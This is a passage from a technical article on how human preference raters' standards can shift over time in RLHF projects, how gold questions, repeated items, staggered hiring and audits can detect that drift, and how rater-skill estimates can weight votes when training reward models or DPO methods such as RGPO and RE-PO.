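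Collecting more votes helps little. A majority of three such raters is right 94% of the time by the new standard but only 76% by the original, and no panel of them, however large, can exceed 80% by the original. When all three agree, the model calculates a 99.5% chance that their answer is right, but the chance that it matches the original standard is about 80%.

The argument holds only if every rater moves away from the original standard. A rater who keeps to it, with an accuracy of 0.85, agrees with each of the others only 64.7% of the time. The model estimates that rater's accuracy at 0.71 and cuts their log-odds weight from 1.73 to 0.90. If half the raters move, we can identify two groups from the votes, but not which one still follows the guidelines.

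For agreement to miss a change, all the votes on a comparison must also come from the same side of that change. A vote from before the change and one from after it agree 64.7% of the time, so adding new votes to old comparisons can reveal a shift that new votes on new comparisons would not.

### How a whole pool can shift

Calibration meetings, in which raters discuss disputed items and settle on how to judge them, are meant to change raters' standards. If the group adopts a team leader's misinterpretation, agreement rises while accuracy falls. This could explain the rise in agreement among the hate-speech raters in Myanmar. Separate meetings for each team are safer in one respect, because teams that settle on different interpretations will disagree on comparisons they both judge.

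Raters could also shift together without discussing anything. One possible cause is strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that it makes raters favour emotional validation, but they have not tested this. The strain may carry over from moderating violent or abusive content, or it may come from distressing prompts in the comparisons themselves, such as messages about self-harm. Affected raters would come to prefer responses that validate a user's feelings at once and put off any advice.

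The paper's arithmetic shows how a small shift could matter. If 20% of votes come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, that response's share of all votes rises by 3 points, however many votes the project collects. A rise from 50% to 53% increases the reward model's score for that response, relative to the other, by 0.12. In an idealised version of training, this multiplies the odds that the language model writes that response instead of the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If λ is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 3.3.

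Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If a workforce of 1,000 raters is split into groups of 200, and votes within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the workforce provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters, so the value of 0.1 is only an illustration.

If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for validating responses should grow as they see more distressing material, and raters who work under the same conditions should change at about the same time. Vote patterns that stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes would count against it. A full test would need records from a developer or its contractors.

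A shared AI tool could change a rater pool's standard overnight, because a new version may reach all its users at once. The dismissals at OpenAI show that some raters use such tools, but not that any pool's standard changed.

The mix of items may also affect how raters judge them. When Zamaraeva and colleagues studied irritating phrases, they kept some older papers in their second batch, partly because earlier research had found that how common a category is in a sample can change how readily people apply it. As training makes crude flattery rarer, raters might start to count mild praise as flattery. They all see much the same responses, so they could all shift together.

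### Rewarding agreement

A project can cause a shift by scoring its raters on agreement. Suppose a rater thinks the shorter response is better but expects 70% of colleagues to vote for the longer one. If the rater earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, they expect a 70% chance of winning it by voting for the longer response and a 30% chance by voting honestly. Once most raters reason this way, they vote for the response they expect others to choose. If they all end up choosing the longer response every time, their agreement and estimated skills are both perfect.

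A pool's standard can also change without any individual changing. In the earlier pool, 60% of raters prefer brief answers and 40% prefer thorough ones. On comparisons between the two kinds, the average pair of raters agrees 51% of the time, and brief answers get 58% of the votes. If the project keeps dismissing the raters who agree least with the rest, it will mostly dismiss people who prefer thorough answers. Once they have all gone, agreement is 82% and brief answers get 90% of the votes. A manager who watches only the agreement rate would think quality had improved.

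In Hata and colleagues' experiment with visible accuracy thresholds, most people who fell below the strict threshold stopped working, which suggests that this kind of selection can be strong. But their scores came from gold questions about pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when their pay depends on matching colleagues' preferences.

### A trend hidden by a new reviewer

Changes in reviewers' standards also matter when people score a deployed AI system over several months, because a change in the scores could come from the system or the reviewers. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using a checklist of nine areas, such as delays, interruptions and audio quality.

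Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored about half the recordings from then on. B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's on the same batches, so the raw average showed almost no improvement, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who scored each recording, the trend was 0.102 standard deviations a month, and a smoothed version of the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period.

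No single correction for B's strictness would have worked, because the difference between A and B depended on what they were judging. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on delays, where a reviewer must decide how long a pause is too long, but the two agreed about whether the video froze. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A, despite giving lower scores overall.

The adjustment works because the two reviewers overlapped. Within a batch, both judge the same version of the agent, so the difference between their average scores measures the difference in severity. A reviewer who scores two batches links them, and these links must connect all the batches, directly or through other reviewers. If A had left on the day B joined, it would have been impossible to tell from the scores whether B was stricter or the agent was worse.

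The method also assumes that neither reviewer gets harder recordings than the other and that each reviewer's severity stays constant. The gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, more than chance would explain, but it showed no trend. Using only A's scores gave a similar estimate of improvement, 0.124 a month.

If A and B had both become more lenient at the same rate, none of these checks would have revealed it. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that such a shared change is "indistinguishable from movement in the agent". A shared increase in leniency of 0.1 standard deviations a month would be enough to account for the adjusted trend.

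They therefore looked for evidence that didn't come from the reviewers. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This supports the view that the agent improved, but only some applicants complain, and the applicant pool also changed. Referrals accounted for 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April, compared with 44% for jobs posted in August.

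The same advice applies when an AI model does the scoring. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of an AI judge as a separate rater. A project should therefore have the old and new versions score some of the same material before switching.

### What different checks would show

To detect a shift that the whole pool shares, a project needs a reference that did not shift with it, such as a fixed answer, an old vote, or a person who hasn't been through the same experience. The table shows what each check would find, using the numbers from the opening example. It assumes that only new comparisons get harder, and that newly trained raters apply the original standard with an accuracy of 0.85.

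| Check | No change | Each rater makes more mistakes | New comparisons get harder | Whole pool shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between current raters on new comparisons | 74.5% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy on gold questions | 85% | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Agreement between old and new votes on old comparisons | 74.5% | 64.7% | 74.5% | 64.7% |
| Agreement between current and newly trained raters on new comparisons | 74.5% | 64.7% | 58.8% | 64.7% |

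Separating all the cases takes two rows together. If accuracy on gold questions falls but current raters still agree as often as before, the likely cause is a shared shift. If both accuracy and agreement fall, the raters are probably making more independent mistakes.

### Gold questions over time

Gold questions can reveal a shift only if the project spreads them over the campaign. A screening test in the first week shows nothing about the sixth month. To detect a fall in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.75, with 5% significance and 80% power, the number of answers needed in each period is

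(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 250

Detecting a fall to 0.80 would take about 900 gold answers. To check the pool as a whole, the project could ask 250 raters one gold question each. To check an individual, it would need 250 answers from that person in each period, which would take five weeks for someone who casts 1,000 votes a week, 5% of them on gold questions.

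The number of different questions also matters. If the project collects its 250 answers on only five questions, there is a 33% chance that the two standards agree on all five, in which case the shift would go unnoticed.

Gold questions can also show what kind of change has happened, if each question has enough answers. When raters just make more mistakes, accuracy falls to around 71% on every question, or about 14 of 20 answers. After a shared shift, about 17 of 20 answers are right on most questions, but only 3 of 20 are right on questions where the standards differ. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the pattern will be less clear, but a question that most raters used to get right and now get wrong is worth examining closely.

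*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends gold questions that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary work. The method uses a reward model to find the comparisons with the clearest winners, and experts can then check the selection. Among the 10% of comparisons where the reward model was most confident, it matched the human choice over 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets examined.

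They tried such questions with 90 raters on the crowdsourcing site Prolific and compared them with questions that gave an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". With both kinds, raters who answered all the test questions correctly were more accurate on other comparisons than raters who missed any. The difference was larger with the realistic questions, so they were better at identifying careful raters. But both kinds test care at one moment, and the experiment did not look for change over time.

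Gold questions with obvious answers help catch careless raters, but they make a shift of standard harder to detect. A helpful answer will usually beat gibberish under both the old standard and the new one. Suppose the two standards give the same answer on 98% of the clearest comparisons, and raters are 98% accurate on these. After a complete shift, accuracy on the gold questions would still be 96%, and detecting the drop from 98% would take about 1,200 answers per period. A project should therefore also include some closer cases that the written guidelines settle, such as a choice between a flattering reply and a blunter one when the rules forbid flattery.

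Gold questions become less useful once raters recognise them. If raters recognise half the questions and always answer those correctly, a fall in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.75 looks like a fall from 0.925 to 0.875, and detecting it takes about 560 answers instead of 250. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and about a hundred questions, because raters can more easily defeat a smaller set. A long campaign would also need new questions to replace the old ones.

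If a project selects new gold questions with a reward model trained on recent votes, and those votes have already shifted, the gold answers will shift too. The project should therefore keep some of the original questions and check the new ones against the written guidelines.

Gold answers can also go out of date. When project managers add a rule against flattery, raters who follow it will fail an old question whose recorded answer is the flattering reply. If the raters with the best records all start missing the same question, the managers should check the recorded answer before blaming the raters.

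Some organisations have used fixed answers for years. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports on practitioners who scored standard cases on a scale of children's functioning. Their average correlation with the reference total scores was 0.990 at first certification, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three, which shows that people can keep ranking cases consistently for years. However, the correlation would not change if everyone became five points stricter. The number of people with usable scores also fell from 315 to 193, and those who left might have drifted more.

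### Old items, new votes

The project can also show raters an old comparison again and see whether they vote the same way. This doesn't require a right answer, so it also works on close calls. To separate change from ordinary inconsistency, the project should compare repeats after a few days with repeats after several months. If raters keep their vote 75% of the time after three days and 65% after three months, the 10-point drop is a better measure of change than the full 35% of votes that differed after three months.

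*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports a study in which medical examiners scored the same filmed exam performances early or late in a sequence. The late scores were 1.3 points lower on average, a difference of 6.2%. The ordinary exam scores showed no significant trend. Since the films were identical, the change must have come from the examiners. This drift occurred within an exam, though, so it doesn't show that standards change over months.

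Old material can reveal a change even when no item appears twice. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, one rater found none of 148 sentences from 2019 papers annoying in the first batch, but four of 100 in the second. If the rater's standard had stayed the same, all four would fall in the second batch by chance only about one time in forty.

Because the researchers mixed sentences from different years in random order, any growing irritation should have affected judgments of both years' sentences, so the difference between 2019 and 2026 is more trustworthy than either rate alone. A feedback project can compare two models in the same way, by having raters judge both models' responses in the same sessions. If raters judge one model in January and the other in June, a change in the raters will look like a difference between the models.

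The main weakness of repeated items is that raters may remember their earlier votes, which can hide a change. Leaving a long gap and many other items between repeats helps. Repeats also don't show whether a rater has got better or worse, since votes change both when a rater finally understands the guidelines and when a rater becomes confused.

### New raters, staggered cohorts and experts

Giving old items to new raters avoids the memory problem, as in Hata and colleagues' re-vote after six months. But the new raters must learn the standard from the original written guidelines. If current raters train them, they may pick up the shifted standard and agree with their trainers. New raters may also disagree because they lack practice rather than because the standard has shifted.

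A project can make this comparison routine by staggering its hiring. For example, it could hire a third of its raters in January, a third in March and a third in May, and give all of them some comparisons in common. If raters' standards shift with time on the job, January raters will agree less often with May raters than with one another. In the opening example, a fully shifted rater and a new one agree 64.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for two raters from the same group. Detecting that gap takes about 340 pairs of votes of each kind.

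Staggering doesn't reveal a change that reaches everyone on the same day, such as an update to a shared AI tool. Departures can also look like drift. If the weakest raters leave within two months, the January group will look better than the May group even though none of its members has improved. The project can reduce this problem by comparing only raters who went on to complete the same length of service, but it must then wait for the later groups to reach that length.

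An expert audit compares the votes directly with the answer the project wants, provided the expert still applies the original standard. If experts have attended the same meetings as the raters, read thousands of the same responses or used the same AI tools, their agreement with the raters proves little. As a precaution, the project can have experts judge some old comparisons again without seeing their earlier verdicts. It can also keep dated verdicts with written reasons, so that a new expert can see whether the reasoning has changed.

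Both precautions add to the already large workload that Liu and colleagues calculated in *How Humans Help LLMs*. A project that suspects a shared shift can instead audit a few hundred votes spread across the whole pool, but it would learn little about any individual rater.

### Monitoring and paying for consistency

Liu and colleagues propose testing raters against themselves. The project duplicates some of a rater's comparisons and counts how often the two votes match. In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of items and guesses on the rest. Even an attentive rater sometimes votes differently the second time, and δ measures how often this happens. The probability of matching votes is

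1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With an expert audit, the probability that the rater matches the expert is

1/2 + c̄η/2

Here c̄ is the average over all items of 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2), where p is the chance that an attentive rater chooses A and p_e is the chance that the expert does. When the comparisons are close, both probabilities are near 1/2, so c̄ is small.

For example, suppose attentive raters choose A 70% of the time on every comparison and the expert chooses it 80% of the time, so c̄ is 0.24. A rater who always pays attention matches the expert on 62.0% of items, and one who guesses on a fifth of items matches on 59.6%, so distinguishing the two takes more than 3,000 audited votes. If δ is 0.1, the first rater repeats their own votes 95% of the time and the second 86%, and about 65 repeats are enough to tell them apart.

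The advantage depends on attentive raters being consistent. In the small study described earlier, raters who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same side 68% of the time. That match rate alone can't show whether the raters were inconsistent while paying attention or were guessing. If they were paying full attention, δ was 0.64, and the test would need about 1,300 repeats. If δ was 0, they were guessing on 64% of items.

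The test also measures only consistency. A rater who always votes for the longer response gets a perfect score without reading anything. A rater who has switched to a new standard also passes if both showings of an item come after the switch.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to base pay on the results. One pays a base wage plus a bonus if the rater's score reaches a pass mark. The other pays in proportion to the share of votes that pass the check, such as the share of repeats that match. For each scheme, they measure the gap between the company's result and the one it could achieve if it could observe raters' effort directly. With n checked items, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore reduces the gap to about 44% of its size under the bonus and to 25% under proportional pay. They also prove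 that no payment scheme can make the gap shrink faster than 1/n.

The bonus does worse because extra effort earns almost nothing once a rater is likely to pass, so the rater relaxes until only a small safety margin remains. When the company checks more items, the score becomes more precise, and the rater needs a smaller margin. In a related paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues find the same slow rate for bonuses based on a broader class of performance estimates.

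These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from payments to real raters. They assume that raters dislike uncertain pay and decide how hard to work with the payment rule in mind. If raters cared only about their average pay, a suitable proportional scheme would close the gap completely, no matter how few items the company checked.

In the payment model, too, only effort changes. A rater who learns a rule between two showings of the same comparison and corrects their vote loses money because the two votes don't match. Paying for consistency over several months would discourage learning and reward raters for remembering their old votes. A project could avoid this by basing pay on repeats shown within the same week and using repeats with longer gaps only to look for drift.

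## Using skill estimates to weight votes in training

Once a project has estimated its raters' skill, it can use the estimates to weight each vote when it trains a reward model or runs DPO. There are several ways to do this, and they can produce quite different models from the same votes.

### Five losses for one disputed comparison

Take the earlier panel of three raters, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. When the best of them votes for A and the other two vote for B, A has a 72% chance of being right. The project could then

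- choose the most probable answer, A, and train on it as if it were certain
- train on the probability, so that the label is 72% A and 28% B
- choose A but scale down the loss for this comparison
- drop the comparison, because 72% falls short of a threshold such as 80%
- put the chance of error inside the likelihood, so that training expects a label like this to be wrong 28% of the time.

Let Δ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The table gives each loss and how strongly it pushes Δ up. A negative number means the loss pushes Δ down, in favour of B.

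| Method | Loss | Push when the model favours B by 2 | Push when the model is indifferent | Push when the model favours A by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | −log σ(Δ) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Probability | −0.72 log σ(Δ) − 0.28 log(1 − σ(Δ)) | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.16 |
| Scaled loss | −0.44 log σ(Δ) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Dropped | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error inside the likelihood | −log(0.72 σ(Δ) + 0.28 (1 − σ(Δ))) | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

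With a scaling weight of 0.44, the scaled loss starts with the same push towards A as the two losses that use the probability, but the three differ once the model favours A or B. Training on the probability moves the model's chance for A towards 72%, from above or below. The scaled loss and the likelihood always push towards A, but the likelihood's push is weak when the model strongly favours B, because it then treats the panel's preference for A as a probable error.

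### Why scaling does not correct errors

Suppose a rater with an accuracy of 0.7 judges thousands of comparisons between a careful reply and a careless one. The careful reply is the wanted answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2 in the reward model's scores. The rater votes for the careful reply in 65% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12). Ordinary training fits that 65% and learns a gap of only 0.63 instead of 2.

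Scaling the loss by 0.4 weakens the pushes from right and wrong votes by the same factor, so they still balance at a gap of 0.63. Scaling can shift influence from weak raters to strong ones, but it can't remove the effect of the remaining errors.

With skill inside the likelihood, the loss for one vote is

−log[ p σ(Δ) + (1 − p)(1 − σ(Δ)) ]

where Δ is now the gap in favour of the response the rater chose. The model expects this rater to be wrong 30% of the time, so it takes a true rate of 88% to explain the 65%, and it learns the correct gap of 2. The formula also covers the inattentive raters that Liu and colleagues describe in *How Humans Help LLMs*, with p = (1 + η)/2 for a rater who pays attention to a share η of the comparisons.

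Training on probabilities can make the problem worse. If the project turns each of this rater's votes into a 70:30 label, the average label for the careful reply is 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 56%, and the learned gap shrinks to 0.24. The rater's mistakes have already moved the votes towards 50%, and the 70:30 labels count those mistakes a second time. The project can avoid this by calculating each probability from both the vote and the model's current prediction. Repeating that calculation as the model improves is EM for the likelihood above, and it recovers the gap of 2.

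Dropping raters is easier but can change the data substantially. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though they had no answer key to show which verdicts were better. Dropping raters can also discard good votes when skill drifts. If a rater's skill falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the project drops everyone whose average is below 0.8, it loses that rater's good early votes along with the poor later ones.

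### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues published Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) in July 2026. The method chooses the most probable answer and then scales the loss. They tested it on MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2.

They first reduced every vote to A, B or tie and fitted a Dawid-Skene model with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater. They discarded comparisons whose most probable answer was a tie. For the rest, they gave each vote for A or B a weight proportional to the rater's reliability score, and measured how one-sided the weighted vote was. With H as the entropy of the two shares in bits, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, the loss is multiplied by

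½ (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

At the default setting of λ = 1, this multiplier ranges from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote. It can be a poor guide to whether the label is right. In the disputed comparison above, using accuracies as the reliability scores, A gets 0.9 / 2.2, or 41%, of the weighted vote, so the multiplier is 0.51, and it would be the same if the chosen label were B. A unanimous panel gets 0.88 whether its members are experts or barely better than chance.

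A simulation by Beskorovainyi suggests that the Dawid-Skene step matters more than this kind of weighted vote. When he weighted simulated raters' votes in proportion to a running reliability score, the resulting labels were barely better than majority-vote labels and clearly worse than Dawid-Skene labels.

Huang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref with DPO and measured how often AI judges preferred its answers to those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday instructions and a length-controlled score that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts.

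| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 31.6% | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO with equal votes | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without votes that raters marked as unsure | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without the Dawid-Skene step | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without loss scaling | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
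| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Full RGPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 2.9 points. Without the skill estimates, the rate fell below that of ordinary DPO. Leaving out the 4% of votes that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses, which requires no skill estimates, gave about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard.

The share of comparisons labelled as ties rose from 12% with equal votes to 29% with RGPO. Neither method trains on ties, so RGPO trained on 19% fewer comparisons. Huang and colleagues also report faster training, which they attribute partly to less noisy data. The smaller dataset probably explains the speedup, since the time per pass through the data also fell by 19%. The gain in quality could also come partly from discarding close comparisons. To test this, the project could discard as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the narrowest votes, and train on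 majority labels for the rest.

Across two language models, two datasets and three training methods, RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. The four scores that fell were all for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MultiPref, its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO, and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO, a related method. On HelpSteer2, its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by about half a point with both methods.

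The largest gains came with a third method, SimPO, on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had performed very poorly. Ordinary SimPO cut Llama's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO, the win rate was 25.6%, still lower than before any preference training.

Each result comes from a single random seed, so the significance tests don't account for differences between training runs. As λ rose from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5, the Arena-Hard win rates were 44.4%, 46.6%, 44.3%, 46.2%, 45.3% and 45.2%. The lack of a pattern suggests that chance moves this score by about a point, though every value is above DPO's 43.7%. The best length-controlled score, 39.1%, came with λ = 3, where the multipliers range only from 0.50 to 0.66, so large differences in weight between comparisons don't seem to be necessary.

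The reliability scores are unstable for raters with few votes. They also penalise raters who avoid ties, because each score is the average accuracy over the three possible answers. A rater who is right on 95% of the comparisons with a clear winner but never votes for a tie scores (0.95 + 0.95 + 0) / 3, or 0.63, just below MultiPref's average of 0.646.

In HelpSteer2, where positions in the list of votes stand in for raters, the six scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and votes in some positions were more generous than in others. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the positions contain useful information. But if a project asks for extra votes only on disputed items, the later positions will contain mostly hard comparisons and will look less reliable regardless of who casts the votes. And since one position can combine votes from many people, its score can't show whether any one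 person's skill changed.

### Learning skill together with the reward

RGPO finishes estimating skill before training starts. A method can also learn skill and the reward model together, so that each vote is checked against the reward model's prediction as well as other raters' votes. This idea goes back to Crowd-BT, a 2013 model that puts each rater's skill inside the Bradley-Terry likelihood, in the form given above.

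Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, applied that likelihood to DPO. Their method alternates between estimating the chance that each vote is right and updating the language model, and a rater's skill is the average of those chances. Suppose a rater with a skill of 0.7 chooses a response that the model gives only a 12% chance of being better. The chance that the vote is right is

0.12 × 0.7 / (0.12 × 0.7 + 0.88 × 0.3) = 0.24

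and the push from this vote falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The calculation uses the model's prediction where Dawid-Skene would use other people's votes, so it works even if nobody else judged the comparison.

On MultiPref, RE-PO estimated a separate skill for each of the 227 raters and raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. These gains are somewhat larger than RGPO's, but the training set-ups differ, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

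In other tests, Cao and colleagues used datasets without rater information and treated all the labels as coming from one rater. The results depended heavily on the starting estimate of that rater's skill. Mistral scored 35.5% with a starting estimate of 0.9, but about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. Ordinary DPO scored 28.5%.

The method depends on the language model starting with reasonably good judgement. If the model and most raters prefer long answers, a rater who does not will get a low skill estimate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

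Some methods instead multiply the gap by the rater's skill, so that the probability of the vote is σ(αΔ). This form suits a rater who reads everything but struggles with fine distinctions. With α = 0.71, such a rater makes the expected choice 80% of the time at a gap of 2 and 97% at a gap of 5. The earlier form suits a rater who sometimes clicks without reading, and so makes mistakes even on easy comparisons. With p = 0.9, that rater also makes the expected choice 80% of the time at a gap of 2, but only 89% at a gap of 5.

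Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compared both forms on data with known answers. One dataset had 250,249 judgements by 4,091 people about which of two faces was older. Plain Bradley-Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best model with rater skill ordered 79.2% correctly. The organisers had already used gold questions to remove unreliable workers, which left little for skill estimates to correct. On 11,763 comparisons of how hard passages were to read, plain Bradley-Terry scored 68.0% and the best model with rater skill scored 70.0%. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the pool, the models with rater skill lost much less accuracy than those without it. The researchers leave RLHF to future work.

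*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) used simulated experts to compare the movements of simulated robots. In one task with two reliable experts, two who guessed and one hostile expert who always chose the worse movement, the multiplied form reached a score of about 950, while the Crowd-BT form levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to around 700. The multiplied form learned a negative α for the hostile expert, which let it use that expert's reversed choices. This works only when reliable experts outnumber hostile ones, because reversing the signs of every expert's skill and of the reward together leaves the likelihood unchanged.

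Each of these methods assigns a rater one fixed skill level. Hosseini and colleagues also describe earlier research by Czempin and colleagues in which a rater's expertise depends on the situation being judged. That approach could represent the programmer who compares code well but essays poorly, but it doesn't track changes in skill over time.

### A weight for each comparison

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each comparison its own weight w in place of the rater's skill:

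−log[ w σ(Δ) + (1 − w)(1 − σ(Δ)) ] + penalty(w)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the comparison has no effect, and below 0.5 training pushes the model towards the rejected response. The method begins with an ordinary DPO model. Labels that match the model's predictions, or conflict with them only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. The method lowers the weights of labels that clearly conflict with the predictions, retrains the model and repeats. The penalty prevents the method from lowering the weight of every label that fits badly.

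This method needs only one vote per comparison and no rater identities. It can catch a mistake by a good rater, whereas weighting by a rater skill of 0.95 would hardly discount that vote. It also doesn't assume that skill stays fixed, because each vote gets its own weight.

But a single vote contains little information about its own reliability. Luo and colleagues calculate that, even if the true gap Δ is known and half of all labels are reversed, the best possible test of whether a given label is reversed has an error rate of 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|), which is 12% at a gap of 2 and 38% at a gap of 0.5. Identifying every reversed label among 20,000 comparisons would require gaps of around 10, and hardly any comparison is in doubt when the gaps are that large.

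A rater's other votes can provide the missing information. If someone clicks at random all afternoon, about half of their votes will be right by chance, and many of the wrong ones will be on close comparisons. Weighting each comparison separately lowers the weight of only the votes that clearly contradict the model. A skill estimate for that afternoon would lower the weight of every vote the rater cast during it.

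For their main test, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. The table shows how often a reward model scored the fine-tuned model's answers higher than those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO is another method that corrects individual comparisons.

| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-Weighted DPO |
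|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The win rates held up well, but better detection of wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. Reliability-Weighted DPO lowered the weights of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO did equally well, even though its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than expected by chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed.

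Drifting raters make systematic mistakes, which are harder to correct than random ones. In a separate simulation, Luo and colleagues reversed labels according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as a rater might start to reward length. With their method, the angle between the learned preference and the true one was 0.566, compared with 0.591 for ordinary training and 0.153 with every label corrected. If a rater's changed standard has already influenced the first DPO model, a method that starts from that model will tend to keep the new standard.

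### Weights that change with time

To allow for drift, the project can replace each rater's fixed skill p with p_j(t), the skill of rater j at the time t of the vote:

−log[ p_j(t) σ(Δ) + (1 − p_j(t))(1 − σ(Δ)) ]

A dynamic Dawid-Skene model can supply these values. For a finished dataset they should come from a smoother, which also uses later votes.

The more probable label can depend on when a rater voted. Suppose the skill of the rater who voted for A in the disputed comparison falls from 0.9 to 0.6 during the campaign, while the other two raters stay at 0.7 and 0.6. A has a 72% chance of being right if the rater voted early, but only 30% if the rater voted late. A fixed skill estimate would give the rater's vote the same weight in both cases.

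Skill estimates are uncertain, especially for short periods. Suppose a rater's current skill is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.6. The average is 0.775, so a vote multiplies the odds in favor of the rater's choice by 0.775 / 0.225, or 3.4. Averaging the two log-odds weights instead would give a factor of 5.3, which overweights the vote. The project should average the skills before converting them to a weight. The uncertainty matters more over many votes, because if the rater's skill is actually 0.6, all of that period's votes are overweighted together. To measure the effect on training, the project can draw several plausible skill histories from the model, train a reward model using the vote weights from each, and compare the results.

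Hierarchical models can apply the shrinkage they use for newcomers across time too, so that a rater's estimate for one week starts from the estimates for neighbouring weeks. If a rater usually has an accuracy of 0.85 but appears to be right on only six of ten items this week, a prior equivalent to 30 votes puts this week's estimate at 0.79 instead of 0.60.

Old weights also need revising when later evidence arrives. If a project finds out in June that a rater's accuracy dropped in April, a reward model trained in May has already learned from the bad votes. Correcting the weights in the database doesn't change that model, so the project has to train it again. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, so they could have revised old weights each time. The paper calls changes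 in raters over time "labeler drift" and describes monitoring for it. The preference rate the researchers tracked stayed roughly constant.

Learning skill together with the reward can make skill estimates wrong when standards change. A reward model trained mostly on votes from before a new rule against flattery will predict the old answers, so it will underestimate the skill of the raters who follow the rule first. The project can avoid this by treating the answers under each version of the guidelines as separate, or by having raters judge the affected comparisons again.

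Two existing methods have a time element, but neither estimates a rater's skill at the date of a vote. RE-PO updates skill with a moving average that follows the order of training batches, not the dates of the votes. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) presents a version of DPO for changing preferences that uses the date of each comparison to give older ones less influence. This makes sense if the wanted answer has changed and the newest votes reflect that, but it favours the worst votes if raters have become tired or moved away from the guidelines.

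### What a project must record

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A lasting pseudonym for each rater | Linking a person's votes across months |
| The date and time of each vote | Using the rater's skill at that moment, and finding patterns within a session |
| The version of the guidelines the rater saw | Separating a change of rule from a change in the rater |
| The versions of the models that wrote the responses | Separating harder comparisons from weaker raters |
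| Every individual vote on each comparison | Measuring agreement between raters, and revising old weights |

Whoever collects the votes needs to plan, as well as record, which raters judge the same comparisons. If raters hired in different months have no comparisons in common, their skill estimates can be compared only through the reward model's predictions.

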